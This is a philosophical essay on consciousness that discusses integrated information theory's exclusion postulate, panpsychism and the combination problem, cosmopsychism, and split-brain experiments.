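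The same neuron might be conscious on its own. Single units form complexes in several of the example networks, and a unit needs only some power over its own later states to do so. In a 2014 essay, *Consciousness*, Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch say that even a light sensor wired to a one-bit memory would have a tiny amount of experience. It would be conscious only of the distinction between "this" and "not this".

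The exclusion postulate forbids overlapping subjects but allows several subjects in one head. The cerebellum contains most of the brain's neurons, but they are organized into small modules that work largely independently, so on this theory it would break up into many tiny complexes. A person's head would then contain one rich subject and a large number of very poor ones. Tononi and Koch expect that the circuits of a computer simulating a brain would probably also form many tiny complexes, but no large one.

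In dreamless sleep, the main complex would break up into smaller ones. Some groups of neurons would then have faint experiences of their own, having felt nothing while the woman was awake because they were part of a more integrated system.

The same rule applies to systems larger than a brain. When two people talk, they form a system with a φs above zero, but each of their main complexes scores far higher, so there is no joint mind. If a future device linked their brains so closely that the joint system scored higher, Tononi and Koch predict that one new mind would replace both of theirs.

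### Grain and ties

The search needs a list of units, and there are many ways to make one. We could divide the same brain into regions, neurons, molecules or atoms. We could update the description every second or every microsecond. We could give a neuron two states, silent and firing, or 256 states, one for each spike count from 0 to 255. Moon and Pae (2018), in *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information*, attribute this difficulty to the theory's basic notions, which are so general that they apply equally well at every level.

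IIT 4.0 uses whichever description gives the system its highest φs. A coarse description can score higher than a fine one because noise lowers φs. If the molecules in a neuron behave erratically but the neuron as a whole fires reliably, a description in terms of neurons may score higher than one in terms of molecules.

Without a further condition, a theorist could raise a score by treating unconnected things as a unit. Albantakis and colleagues therefore require each unit to have a higher φs than any of its subsets. They don't require it to have a higher φs than the larger sets that contain it, because they don't regard a unit as something that exists in its own right.

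Tononi and Koch thought that the right grain for human consciousness was probably neurons over about 100 milliseconds. *Shannon information and integrated information* (Zaeemzadeh and Tononi, 2024) still describes the main complex at the level of individual neurons. If that is the right grain, the molecules and particles in the woman's main complex are not conscious, so the smallest-parts claim is false. According to Mørch, though, even an atom or a proton has some integrated information, so it would be slightly conscious if it were not part of a larger complex.

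The rule also applies to time. Experiences that involve the same neurons can't overlap, so Tononi and Koch suggest that the apparently continuous stream of consciousness is a series of separate snapshots.

Two systems that tie for the highest score are both conscious if they have no units in common. If they overlap, Marshall and colleagues hold that neither is conscious, and the system with the next highest score is considered. Suppose three identical units are connected so that each pair scores 0.30, all three together score 0.29, and single units score much less. The pairs overlap, so none of them is conscious. The trio is then conscious, although it scores less than each pair. If a slightly stronger link raised one pair's score to 0.31, that pair would be conscious instead of the trio.

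Exact ties arise in symmetrical networks but would be surprising between large systems in a brain. Still, the rule makes whether an experience exists depend on two scores being exactly equal. Mørch points out that a chain of ties could in principle push consciousness down from a large system to its smallest components, which is hard to believe. Moon and Pae ask what happens if a large stretch of cortex, described coarsely, ties with a few neurons in the visual cortex, described finely. If the neurons lie within that stretch, the same rule would presumably make both unconscious.

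### Why only one system?

Supporters of the theory give several reasons for rejecting the simpler view that every system with a φs above zero is conscious to the degree that it is integrated.

One reason integrated information theory picks a single system is its exclusion axiom, which holds that experience is definite. Tononi and Koch say that someone lying in bed and looking at her legs does not have a second experience of the same scene without colour, or without its left half. Blackmon (2021), in *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems*, replies that this shows only what one subject experiences, since someone else in the same head might see the scene in black and white. Mørch cites David Chalmers as a critic of the idea that introspection shows consciousness does not overlap, and adds that rejecting the exclusion axiom, or its translation into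 a postulate, would not greatly affect the rest of the theory.

These critics seem right. Two clubs can each have a definite list of members and still share some members. Similarly, two experiences could each have exact borders even if they involved some of the same neurons. The axiom concerns the contents of an experience, while the postulate concerns which physical systems have experiences, so the step from one to the other needs further support. Moon and Pae think there are similar gaps between the axioms and the postulates in general.

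Albantakis and colleagues try to justify excluding overlapping sets with the principle of maximal existence, that "what exists is what exists the most". They argue that if having the highest φs is the reason to treat a set as one entity, it is also the reason to deny that status to any set that overlaps with it. But it is disputed whether the reason is having the highest φs or just having some. Someone who thinks that a set exists as one entity to the degree that it is integrated has no reason to deny that less integrated sets exist to a lesser degree.

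Tononi and Koch also appeal to parsimony. If a neuron's effects already count towards one complex, including them in an overlapping complex as well would count them twice. In a passage that Blackmon quotes, Tononi compares the postulate to Occam's razor, because the additional causal structures would make no further difference.

Double counting is a mistake only if someone adds up the results, as in adding a man's weight to the weights of his parts. The theory also allows overlapping causes within a complex. In the conscious pair from the three-unit network, each unit has its own causes and effects, and so do the two together. Albantakis and colleagues count all of these towards the pair's experience, because none of them reduces to the others. A theorist who accepts overlap within a complex needs a special reason to reject it between whole systems.

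Blackmon adds that parsimony can also count against the exclusion postulate. The postulate reduces the number of conscious things, but it also divides physically identical things into conscious and unconscious ones, and it makes a thing's consciousness depend on more than the thing itself. Recognising that a part is conscious adds no new matter, since the part was already there.

### Two duplicates, only one of them conscious

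Blackmon's placement argument applies the case of the copy in the vat to IIT. Let S be an integrated part of a larger conscious system, T, and let S\* be an exact duplicate of S that receives the same signals but is not part of any such system. Under IIT, S is not conscious, because it overlaps with T, which scores higher. S\* is conscious, because nothing that overlaps with it scores higher. IIT therefore implies that two systems can be physically identical and behave identically even though only one of them is conscious.

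IIT therefore accepts that the copy in the vat is conscious and rejects the premise that exact duplicates are alike in consciousness. One uncomfortable consequence, Blackmon argues, is that the "zombies" philosophers imagine, which are physically identical to conscious beings but feel nothing, probably exist. Under IIT, very simple systems can be conscious, and some of them probably have duplicates inside larger complexes. Another consequence is that neuroscientists could turn a person into a zombie by embedding her main complex in a larger system with a higher score, even if every neuron behaved exactly as it would have otherwise.

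There is also a puzzle about knowledge. If the woman knows that she is conscious and that IIT is true, she can infer that no system in the universe that includes her main complex has a higher φs. It is surprising that she could learn this from her own experience. An embedded duplicate of her main complex would reason the same way and reach a false conclusion.

A supporter of IIT can answer that none of this is inconsistent. IIT holds that experience is intrinsic, but Mørch interprets this as meaning that experience exists for itself, which a system achieves by having causes and effects within itself. Experience can exist for itself in this sense and still depend on what surrounds the system. Other theories face the problem too, since Mørch's trilemma shows that they can avoid overlapping subjects only by accepting similar drawbacks.

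Blackmon and Mørch disagree about whether dualism would help. Mørch calls a property intrinsic if it doesn't consist even partly in facts about other things, so an experience that maximal integration merely caused would still be intrinsic. Blackmon requires any physical duplicate of a thing to share its intrinsic properties. By that standard, a law of nature that gave an experience to S\* and not to S would not solve the problem.

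### A trillion brains

Whether a system is the best integrated in its neighbourhood can also depend on things far away. Mørch imagines ten brains connected in a grid, each linked in the same way to a few neighbours. The grid has far less integrated information than any one of the brains, so each person remains conscious. Adding more brains slowly raises the grid's integrated information but leaves each brain's unchanged. Eventually, perhaps with the trillionth brain, the grid has more than any of its members. At that instant every person in the grid loses consciousness, including those too far away for any signal from the new brain to have reached them.

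Mørch doesn't think the distance makes this much worse. If someone taller enters at the far end of a very large hall, the man who was tallest loses that distinction without anything crossing the hall to affect him. Distance would matter if the last brain had to cause something to happen in the others, but on this theory it only changes how they compare with the whole. It is harder to accept that having a headache could depend on a comparison at all.

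Tononi told Mørch that noise would limit the growth of a real grid. If copying in the ring of six units were perfect, its φs would be 2, as it would be for a ring of any length. With a reliability of 0.982, the first factor in the formula shrinks with every added unit, and by the same calculation a ring of a hundred units would score only about 0.3. Mørch accepts that noise might prevent a grid of brains from scoring higher than its members. But a grid without noise still seems possible in principle, and a real grid could score higher than its members if they were conscious but scored much lower than a brain.

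Under the search procedure, a system can also lose consciousness because of damage to another system that it doesn't overlap with. Suppose X scores 3, Y scores 2 and Z scores 1, and Y overlaps with both X and Z, which share no units. X excludes Y, so X and Z are both conscious. Now suppose damage to a part of X outside Y lowers X's score to 1.5 without changing the other two. Y then has the highest score and excludes both X and Z, so Z is no longer conscious.

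### Conscious grids

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a different objection involving grids. Mørch reports his point that simple repetitive structures, including grids and networks called expander graphs, can have very high integrated information even though they seem to have nothing to do with consciousness. Moon and Pae note that, under the theory, even a lattice made of a single kind of logic gate could be more conscious than a human being. Tononi accepted this consequence, arguing in part that the brain areas that seem to support a high level of consciousness are themselves arranged like grids.

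That reply shows that the intuition against conscious grids isn't decisive, since we have little evidence for intuitions about how a grid feels from the inside, but it doesn't establish that a grid is enough for consciousness. The grid-like areas we associate with experience belong to living brains, where they work with memory, attention and action, and people can report what they see. Someone who thinks those connections matter will not be persuaded by the example of the posterior cortex.

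The exclusion postulate makes Aaronson's point more serious for human beings. If a simple structure can score arbitrarily high, then incorporating people into a large and reliable enough grid could end their experiences, even if the grid did nothing useful. Without the postulate, his point would imply at worst that some dull structures are also conscious.

### How the theory has fared in experiments

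Some of the evidence for IIT comes from sending a magnetic pulse into the cortex and recording the response. In conscious people, the response spreads widely and varies from place to place. In deep sleep and under several anaesthetics, it stays local or becomes uniform. Tononi and Koch report that an index based on this difference had separated conscious from unconscious states in everyone tested by 2014. The index is only a rough stand-in for integrated information, and other theories could probably accommodate the result.

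A more demanding test appeared in *Nature* in 2025. In the Cogitate Consortium, supporters of IIT and of global workspace theory agreed in advance on each theory's predictions, and researchers then recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images. IIT's supporters predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would carry information about an image for as long as a person saw it, and would stay synchronised throughout. The researchers found the lasting activity but not the lasting synchrony. An important prediction of global workspace theory also failed, because the expected burst of activity when an image disappeared was mostly absent.

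Neither kind of experiment provides evidence for or against the exclusion postulate. Both are about where consciousness occurs in a brain and what accompanies it, and their results would be the same if the main complex shared the woman's head with a billion overlapping subjects. A person could therefore accept whatever support the experiments give to integrated information and still reject exclusion.

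### IIT without exclusion

Blackmon recommends this. Any system with some integrated information would then be conscious to a corresponding degree, even if it was part of a larger system. In the three-unit network, the pair, the trio and the single unit would all be conscious. In the woman's case, the main complex, the main complex minus N, and the whole brain would all be conscious. The large-part claim would be true. Something close to the all-sizes claim would be true too, because, as Mørch notes, social groups and the solar system also have some integrated information. Two people in conversation would form a third subject, though presumably one with very little consciousness.

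Mørch thinks the strangest of these results don't really come from overlap. A conscious solar system is hard to believe in because it is conscious, not because it overlaps with conscious people. Someone who already accepts that atoms have experiences and that a brain contains overlapping subjects shouldn't find overlap at other scales much harder to accept.

Dropping the exclusion postulate would make unconsciousness harder to explain, however. A brain in deep sleep or under an anaesthetic still has some integrated information. The postulate lets a theorist say that the large system is unconscious because smaller parts of it now have more. Without the postulate, the theorist would have to accept that the system is still dimly conscious. They could claim that people forget such dim states, but Mørch considers this somewhat ad hoc, since it isn't clear why a dim experience should leave no memory.

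Giving up exclusion would not make consciousness fully intrinsic either. Mørch credits Tononi with pointing out that a system's integrated information depends on its background even when the background isn't changing what the system does. Suppose that unit A copies unit B, and that B turns on only if A and an outside unit, C, are both on. A and B are both off now, so B will stay off whatever C does. If C is on, A has power over B, because turning A on would turn B on. If C is off, A has no such power, and the pair's score drops to zero. Switching C on or off can therefore change whether the pair is conscious without altering A or B. To ensure that exact duplicates are always alike in consciousness, a theorist would have to change the definition of φs as well as give up exclusion.

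## Whether many small experiences could make up one mind

The removal argument starts from a conscious brain and works down to its parts, but panpsychists who accept the smallest-parts claim start with particles and have to explain how the particles' experiences could make up the mind of the woman with the headache. When a critic asked whether electrons are supposed to have perceptions, memories or emotions, Roelofs replied on The Brains Blog that panpsychists unanimously say no. They claim only that there is something it is like to be an electron, however simple.

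### Why anyone thinks that electrons are conscious

Physicists describe an electron by what it does. Its mass is a tendency to resist acceleration and attract other things with mass, and its charge is a tendency to repel some things and attract others. This description leaves out what an electron is like apart from its behaviour. In *The Phenomenal Bonding Solution to the Combination Problem*, the philosopher Philip Goff argues that the only thing we know about what matter is like in itself is that some of it, the matter in brains, is conscious. The simplest guess, he says, is that the rest of matter is conscious too.

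Seager (2010), in *Panpsychism, Aggregation and Combinatorial Infusion*, notes that many people would rather suppose that matter has an unknown inner nature that isn't mental, and that some philosophers of physics deny that matter needs an inner nature. Brains are also a tiny and unusual sample of matter to generalize from, though a panpsychist can answer that the electrons in a brain are no different from those in a table.

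Panpsychism might also explain how experiences can have physical effects. Dualists struggle to explain how the woman's headache could help make her reach for an aspirin if physical causes are already enough. According to Chalmers, in *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*, panpsychists can say that a particle's experience underlies its mass or charge, and so has the effects physicists attribute to those properties. The headache then has effects too if it consists entirely of particles' experiences, as constitutive panpsychism holds. A headache that merely accompanied those experiences would raise the same problem as the dualist's.

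### James's hundred feelings

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James attacked the "mind-dust" theory, which holds that mental states are made up of many elementary ones. He argued that if a hundred feelings were packed as close together as possible, each would remain the feeling it was, "shut in its own skin" and ignorant of the others. If the group did acquire a consciousness, that would be a hundred-and-first feeling and a totally new fact. Some curious law of nature might make it appear whenever the hundred came together, but nobody could deduce it from them. Similarly, if twelve men stood in a row and each thought as hard as he could of a different word from a twelve-word sentence, nobody would be thinking the whole sentence.

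The example of the twelve men resembles Kant's verse. The men do not work together as the parts of a brain do, but it isn't clear that cooperation would combine their thoughts into one mind. If they whisper their words to each other, each man ends up thinking the whole sentence, and there is still no thirteenth thinker.

Goff points out that James also had a more general reason for this conclusion, the belief that nothing ever really combines. On his view, water is only the old hydrogen and oxygen atoms in new positions, from which they affect our senses in new ways. Chalmers replies that most philosophers think molecules exist whether or not anyone perceives them, so this premise has little force against panpsychism. James's examples don't depend on the premise, because they point to a difference between feelings and atoms. Someone who knew enough about the atoms could work out how water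 behaves, but knowing all about the hundred feelings doesn't seem to reveal whether there is a hundred-and-first.

### Subjects, qualities and structure

Philosophers call the general difficulty the combination problem. Chalmers divides it according to three features of human experience, which belongs to a subject, has particular qualities, and has a complex structure. James's examples concern subjects. Even if small subjects could make up a larger one, a panpsychist would still have to explain why the larger one sees red and why its visual field is laid out as it is.

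Physics has only a handful of basic properties, so if each of them has one kind of experience underlying it, particles have only a handful of kinds of experience between them, too few to match the vast range of colours, sounds and smells that people experience. Roelofs suggests that the basic qualities blend. Someone who sees orange may experience both red and yellow, as someone who sees a red patch next to a yellow one does, but without being able to attend to either colour separately. Red itself may be a blend of qualities that no human being ever experiences unmixed.

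Chalmers objects that we can conceive of the basic qualities being present in a brain without blending, so the proposal does not provide the explanation panpsychists promised. Panpsychists could instead say that particles already have the full range of qualities found in human experience. But then most of those qualities would have no effects, because there are too few physical properties for them all to underlie.

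The structural difficulty is that the woman's visual field is not structured like her brain. If the experiences of her particles are arranged as the particles are, they should combine into something structured like brain tissue, not like a scene with a window in the middle. Chalmers considers this one of the more powerful arguments against constitutive panpsychism. The most promising reply is that the information her brain carries about the scene does have the right structure. But that information is only one of many patterns in the brain, and it is hard to see why the particles' experiences should combine in that pattern when their masses and charges do not.

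Mendelovici, in *Panpsychism's combination problem is a problem for everyone*, argues that everyone has to explain how experiences become unified, how mental structure arises, and how new ranges of qualities appear. That is a fair reply to critics who treat these problems as unique to panpsychism. It helps less with the problem of combining subjects, because a physicalist who thinks that neurons feel nothing doesn't have to explain how billions of separate points of view could add up to one.

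### Goff's twins

Many panpsychists can conceive of zombies, conclude that the physical facts do not explain consciousness, and so reject physicalism. In *Why Panpsychism doesn't Help Us Explain Consciousness* (2009), Goff turned James's complaint into an argument against them. Goff asks them to imagine a duplicate of Goff in which every particle feels slight pain. If someone sticks a knife into this "pained twin", it screams and runs away, but nothing in it feels the agony that Goff would feel. This seems just as coherent as an ordinary zombie.

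A panpsychist might object that Goff has given the particles the wrong experiences, so Goff gives them the ones most helpful to panpsychism. Suppose that Goff is cold and tired and can smell roast beef. In his "fragmented twin", one particle feels cold, another feels tired, and a third smells roast beef. Every part of Goff's experience is present, but we can still conceive that nobody has all the parts together.

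Goff explains both cases by a principle called No Summing of Subjects. It holds that the existence of some subjects with certain experiences never entails, by reasoning alone, that any other subject exists. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If the experiences of a person's particles explained the person's experience, reason alone could take us from the first to the second.
2. By No Summing of Subjects, it could do so only if one of the particles already had the person's experience.
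3. No particle does.

So the particles' experiences do not explain the person's. The third premise can be questioned, but a particle with a whole human mental life would be very strange. Its experience would have to reflect what the entire body was doing, even though a single particle could have hardly any effect on the body.

Physicalists who think that zombies are conceivable but impossible can say the same about the twins. Panpsychists who have used zombies to argue against physicalism can't easily do so. Goff explains why more precisely in later work. We can conceive of seven stacked Lego bricks that don't make up a tower, as philosophers who deny that composite objects exist do. That doesn't show that this is possible, because our idea of a Lego brick doesn't reveal everything about what a brick is. But Goff thinks that attending to a pain does reveal what it is for something to feel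 that way. So when we conceive of pained subjects without a further subject, nothing hidden in the pains could make this impossible.

The natural reply to doubts that small experiences could make up one mind is that something about experience is hidden. The philosopher Galen Strawson holds this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Solutions to the Subject-Summing Problem*. Philip Goff answers that if hidden properties are needed to produce human consciousness, they might as well produce it on their own, and we then need not say that particles are conscious.

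This is a good argument against the claim that the experiences of parts explain the experience of a whole, but it shows less than it may appear to. It doesn't show that particles feel nothing, or that a whole and its parts can't both be conscious. It also doesn't affect the removal argument, which doesn't depend on the woman being conscious because her brain minus N is conscious.

### Small subjects that disappear

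If the hundred feelings no longer exist once they have combined, James's question about how they relate to the hundred-and-first does not arise. Seager develops this idea, a version of the fusion view that Mørch also defends, under the name "combinatorial infusion", proposing that small minds lose their identity in forming a large one. The alternative is that consciousness adds up as mass does, with the whole getting its consciousness from its parts as a rock gets its mass from the masses of its parts. Seager sees two objections to this. Nobody can say how feelings would add up, and a mere sum would have no effects beyond those of the things summed.

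The classical black hole is a physical model of how many things could become one. Whatever matter collapses to form it, its mass, angular momentum and electric charge describe it completely. It has size but, in Seager's view, no parts. Quantum entanglement is another candidate, because entangled particles have a joint state that can't be reduced to a separate state for each particle. In both cases, the laws and the ingredients determine what results, so Seager thinks the new whole does not appear by magic.

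If human minds arise in this way, the particles in the relevant region of the woman's brain feel nothing while she is awake, and the smallest-parts claim is false of some particles in every conscious person's brain. If the fused mind has no parts, it has no conscious parts, which agrees with Descartes's view that the mind is indivisible but doesn't require a soul.

But there is little sign that this happens in a brain, as Seager admits. A brain is hot and noisy, which tends to destroy entanglement, and its neurons remain separate objects that a surgeon can remove one at a time. Seager suggests that minds might fuse while the brain does something less exotic, such as firing many neurons in synchrony. Mørch holds that the fused mind could have parts as long as it is more basic than they are, and that integrated information theory's exclusion postulate could specify when fusion happens.

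Chalmers raises a difficulty for both suggestions. Panpsychists said that a particle's experience underlies its mass and charge. If the experience disappears into a larger one, the particle should disappear too, but an electron in the woman's brain keeps its mass and charge. A panpsychist could say that the large experience now underlies the mass and charge of every particle in the region. It would then be puzzling that those particles obey the same laws as particles outside, which still have experiences of their own.

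Goff questions what panpsychism adds. If small experiences can change into a large one under special conditions, he asks, why couldn't unconscious matter change into a conscious brain under the same conditions? In *Building minds*, Lewtas (2017) offers a possible answer by treating combination as a transformation that conserves consciousness. Minds would then form from earlier experience, as compounds form from earlier matter. That gives panpsychists a reason to want conscious ingredients, but no evidence that consciousness is conserved.

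### Small subjects tied together by a relation

On another proposal, the small subjects keep their experiences, and a relation between them, which Goff calls phenomenal bonding, brings a further subject into existence. Goff defends this as a way round the argument from the twins, which shows that subjects don't produce a further subject merely by existing. Engine parts don't produce an engine merely by existing either; they have to be put together in the right way. Similarly, subjects may produce a further subject when they stand in the right relation.

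Nobody can say what this relation is like, and Goff explains why we shouldn't expect to. Physics describes only mathematical and causal relations, and if we add those to the fragmented twin, its subjects still seem isolated. Introspection doesn't help because each of us can introspect only one subject, so we never observe how two are related.

Goff raised an objection to this in 2009. A mysterious relation that makes a conscious person out of conscious particles might just as well make one out of unconscious particles, so the particles' consciousness doesn't help explain the person's. The later reply is that the case for conscious particles rests on what physics leaves out, and doesn't require them to help explain human minds. This reply is consistent, but it gives up one of the main attractions of panpsychism. On this view, human consciousness depends on an unknown relation, so a physicalist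 who also relies on one is no worse off.

The relation that joins small experiences into one mind also has to hold between the right things. Dainton and Miller suggest that it is the phenomenal unity we know from our own experience. Chalmers asks whether it is transitive, meaning that if A is joined to B and B to C, then A is joined to C. If it is, and if it corresponds to something as widespread as distance or causation, it joins every particle to every other, and there is one gigantic subject. If it isn't, every bonded pair may be a subject, leaving vast numbers of tiny subjects but nothing like a person. To produce a person, the relation would have to join the particles in her brain only to one another, and no basic physical relation does that.

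Goff is willing to let bonding hold everywhere. On this version, bonding is what distance is like in itself, and any things in space make up a subject, including the particles of one person's nose, another person's teeth and the planet Venus. He argues that if only organisms were conscious, it would be vague where consciousness begins, since there is no exact moment at which a sperm and an egg become an organism. Goff thinks that a word is vague when nobody has chosen between its possible precise meanings, and a panpsychist can't easily list precise meanings for "conscious". That leaves two answers with no arbitrary boundary, that subjects never combine and that they always do. If people are composite subjects, only the second can be true.

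Someone who accepts in-between cases of consciousness, as Schwitzgebel and Nelson do, can reject this argument. Anyone who accepts the argument must accept the all-sizes claim in its strongest form. Even more restrained versions of bonding imply a good deal of overlap between conscious things. According to *A Reply to S Siddharth’s ‘Against Phenomenal Bonding’*, supporters of bonding think that the person, the particles and large parts of the person's brain are all conscious, and that these large parts share some of the person's experiences.

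### Small subjects that share their experiences

Roelofs avoids the hundred-and-first feeling in a different way, by holding that a whole has the same experiences as its parts. There are then a hundred feelings and a hundred and one subjects that have them, the hundred parts and the whole.

Roelofs calls the principle Experience Inheritance and applies it without exception, so a table counts as conscious. So does an object made up of the front half of a trout and the back half of a turkey. That object's consciousness is nothing beyond the consciousness of its parts, just as the object adds no gills or wings to the world. On The Brains Blog, Roelofs adds a stricter principle for the sophisticated consciousness people usually mean when they ask whether fish or plants are conscious. A whole shares such an experience only to the extent that it responds to, controls and coordinates with what happens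 elsewhere in the whole. A table would therefore have bare experience but not a point of view worth calling a mind.

Someone who already accepts overlapping subjects has to give up less to hold this view than to hold the others. It needs no vanishing particles or unknown relation, and it adds no new experiences that would compete with physical causes. But Chalmers objects that we can conceive of particles having experiences that their wholes lack, so Experience Inheritance can't be established by reason alone. One reply is that a whole is so nearly identical to its parts that it must have their experiences. Wholes that lack them would then be incoherent, but they seem coherent, and only a strong argument about parts and wholes could outweigh that impression. Another reply is that inheritance is a basic law of nature, but this abandons the aim of deducing human consciousness from that of particles.

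A more serious difficulty is that inheritance doesn't explain how experiences are unified. By this principle, James's row of men has all twelve thoughts, and the fragmented twin feels cold, feels tired and smells roast beef. It doesn't follow that the twin has these experiences together, as Goff does, and the example was meant to bring out that difference. Roelofs therefore also needs to explain what unifies the inherited experiences. The comparison with the visible front of a coffee cup is meant to do this, since each experience would seem to be one side of something larger. But a solitary electron's experience presumably has no further side. If it gains one when the electron enters a brain, that change needs explaining, which is close to the problem that bonding was supposed to solve.

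Denying that there are any small subjects would avoid all these difficulties. In *Panpsychism and Neutral Monism*, Sam Coleman proposes that matter consists of qualities like the ones we experience, except that nobody is experiencing them. On this view, there are no small subjects to combine, and the smallest-parts claim is false. Coleman still has to explain how anyone becomes aware of these qualities. Chalmers reports that Coleman explains awareness by its functional role, and objects that this invites the same doubts as functionalism about experience itself.

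### The universe as the basic subject

Cosmopsychists start with the mind of the universe, so they don't have to explain how the experiences of particles combine into one mind. Quantum theory gives this view some support, since on some interpretations everything is entangled with everything else and only the universe as a whole has a complete state of its own.

On the simplest version of cosmopsychism, each of us is identical to the universe. Chalmers points out that there would then be only one subject, and everyone would have the same experiences. Since a stranger doesn't have the woman's headache, cosmopsychists usually say that she is a lesser subject within the universe. The philosopher Miri Albahari calls the difficulty of explaining such lesser subjects the decombination problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, we can conceive of a conscious universe in which nothing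 smaller is conscious, just as we can conceive of conscious particles that make up no conscious person. The structural problem also returns, because it is hard to see why the experience of an entire universe should contain anything shaped like one person's view of a bedroom.

Cosmopsychists have tried to narrow the gap. Itay Shani grants that the universe's mind can't wholly explain a human mind but thinks it can explain why people have a perspective and a capacity for experience. Shani and Keppler, in *Beyond Combination*, develop a version based on stochastic electrodynamics, a non-standard theory in which matter interacts with a fluctuating background field that fills space. They ground ordinary experience in an all-pervading cosmic consciousness. Goff, in *How Exactly does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness*, proposes a hybrid on which human subjects are something new but the character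 of their experiences is not. His is probably the most candid of these proposals, since he concedes that the existence of a lesser subject doesn't follow from that of the greater one.

Cosmopsychism implies that at least one conscious thing has conscious proper parts, which is why Miller's contradiction argument first arose as a problem for it. But it doesn't settle which parts are conscious, so a cosmopsychist needs a rule for deciding which parts of the universe are subjects. The rule has to explain why the woman is a subject and determine whether her left hemisphere or her brain minus N is one too. Starting with the universe as a whole doesn't help, because it contains all of them equally.

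### If matter has no smallest parts

Physicists have found no parts inside electrons or quarks, but experiments can only probe down to a certain scale, so every piece of matter might have smaller pieces, without end. Goff defines panpsychism as the view that all "physical ultimates" are conscious, and suggests in a footnote that an ultimate may be an object with no proper parts. If matter divides forever, no such objects exist. The claim that all ultimates are conscious would then be true only because there are no ultimates, and a physicalist could accept it.

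The smallest-parts claim can be improved by saying that every piece below some size is conscious. It then implies that an electron contains conscious pieces, each of which contains more, so any speck of dust contains infinitely many subjects. This is coherent, but there is less reason to believe it. The argument from what physics leaves out was a reason to attribute an inner nature to the things physicists treat as basic, and on this version nothing is basic. Also, if each subject has its experiences only because its parts have them, the explanation of any experience never ends.

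Some properties don't depend on there being smallest parts. Every portion of a continuous fluid, however small, has a mass, which is the fluid's density at each point added up over the portion's volume. A panpsychist could say that consciousness is spread through matter in this way, but density at a point is not the mass of a tiny object, and its counterpart in consciousness would presumably not be the experience of a tiny subject. The basic facts would then concern something from which experience arises, which is closer to Coleman's unexperienced qualities than to panpsychism.

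It may be better to drop the assumption that basic things must be small. According to the thesis *Panpsychism and Cosmopsychism*, starting from the cosmos avoids "the problem of infinite decomposition", because the explanation begins with the whole and doesn't depend on how far down the parts go.

Things of intermediate size could be basic too. Seager defends the idea that something can take up space without having parts, and cites the physicist Brian Greene's remark that the strings of string theory may have length although it makes no sense to ask what they are made of. If such a string were conscious, its left half would not be a second subject, because there would be no separate object there to have an experience. Leibniz held that a body can be divided endlessly and contains infinitely many minds, but that each mind has no parts and nobody could ever reach one by cutting.

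## What cutting the corpus callosum does to consciousness

The corpus callosum is a bundle of some 200 million fibres that joins the two cerebral hemispheres. According to Oxford University Press's *Conscious unity, split perception* (2017), surgeons began severing it in the 1940s to help people with otherwise untreatable epilepsy. Without these fibres, a seizure that starts on one side is less likely to spread to the other. In some patients surgeons also cut smaller bundles between the hemispheres, but they left the brain stem and other deep structures whole, so some indirect connections remain even when the entire corpus callosum is cut.

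At first the operation seemed to have little effect on the mind. But the neuroscientist Roger Sperry had found that in animals, each separated hemisphere perceived, learned and remembered independently. According to The Scientist's *Split Brain Syndrome*, he suspected that the early tests on patients had missed something. In the 1960s Sperry and a graduate student, Michael Gazzaniga, began testing patients' hemispheres one at a time.

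### The classic experiments

The method works because each hemisphere receives signals from the opposite half of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand. In most people, only the left hemisphere controls speech. While the patient stares at a point in the middle of a screen, the experimenter briefly flashes a word or picture on one side of the point and asks the patient to respond aloud, with the right hand or with the left hand.

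If the word "key" appears on the right, the patient says "key". If it appears on the left, the patient says nothing was there but can pick out a key with the left hand. According to a post on the philosophy site iCog, when "key" appears on the left and "ring" on the right, the patient picks out a key with the left hand and a ring with the right, never a keyring, and reports seeing only "ring".

One famous patient, Joe, saw the word "Texas" on the left and drew a cowboy hat with his left hand, but could not explain why. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes a guessing game that experimenters taught him. They flashed a digit on the left, Joe guessed aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down to show whether the next guess should be higher or lower, until he eventually said the right digit. This looks like two agents talking to each other, though de Haan and colleagues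 note that Joe may have known the answer all along and used the game to find the word for it.

These results suggested that the operation leaves two conscious beings in one head, only one of which can speak, but other findings don't fit that interpretation. Outside the laboratory, split-brain patients behave like anyone else and say that they feel unchanged. Most of them can't tell whether two shapes on opposite sides of the screen are the same, but they can tell whether two tilted lines on opposite sides would meet if extended. If a dot flashes on one side and then another on the other side, they can tell whether the two look like one moving dot.

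### Pinto's two patients

Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain*, tested how far the classic pattern holds. Earlier researchers had mostly described it without measuring how strongly a patient's answers depended on the hand used. Pinto's group ran five experiments over several years with two patients (Jarrett 2017, *Looks like we're going to have to re-write the textbooks*). Scans confirmed that the callosotomies were complete. The patients had to locate or identify shapes or pictures, or compare two of them, answering aloud or by pointing with either hand.

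The patients could not compare shapes across the two halves of the visual field, as the classic account predicts. But contrary to that account, they could report where something was, how it was tilted and what it was far better than chance anywhere in the visual field, and it made no difference whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or the voice. The same was true when they said they were confident, and Pinto and colleagues took confidence as a sign that the patients had consciously seen the stimulus.

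In one comparison that de Haan and colleagues describe, a patient matched pictures to each other better when they appeared in the left half of the visual field, and matched them to words much better when they appeared in the right half. The two hemispheres thus seemed to do different work, but the patient could report the results of either one aloud or with either hand. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves one conscious subject, who sees both halves of the visual field but cannot combine them.

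Pinto's group continued to defend this view. In a 2023 follow-up, *Visual integration across fixation*, they reported that a split-brain patient no longer combined visual information automatically but could still do so deliberately, and did not notice the difference. Edward de Haan, who worked on the 2017 experiments, presented their findings again in March 2026 at a symposium whose abstracts appear in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026). His conclusion was more cautious. The 2017 paper had concluded that the operation "does not create two independent conscious perceivers", whereas de Haan's abstract says that it "does not necessarily" create two independent conscious agents.

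### How information could cross without the callosum

Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying control over the body*, offer other explanations of Pinto's results. The simplest is that each hemisphere can control either hand well enough to point. If so, a patient who sees a dot on the left and points to it with the right hand may be using only the right hemisphere. Another is that the deep connections that survive the operation carry rough information about where things are.

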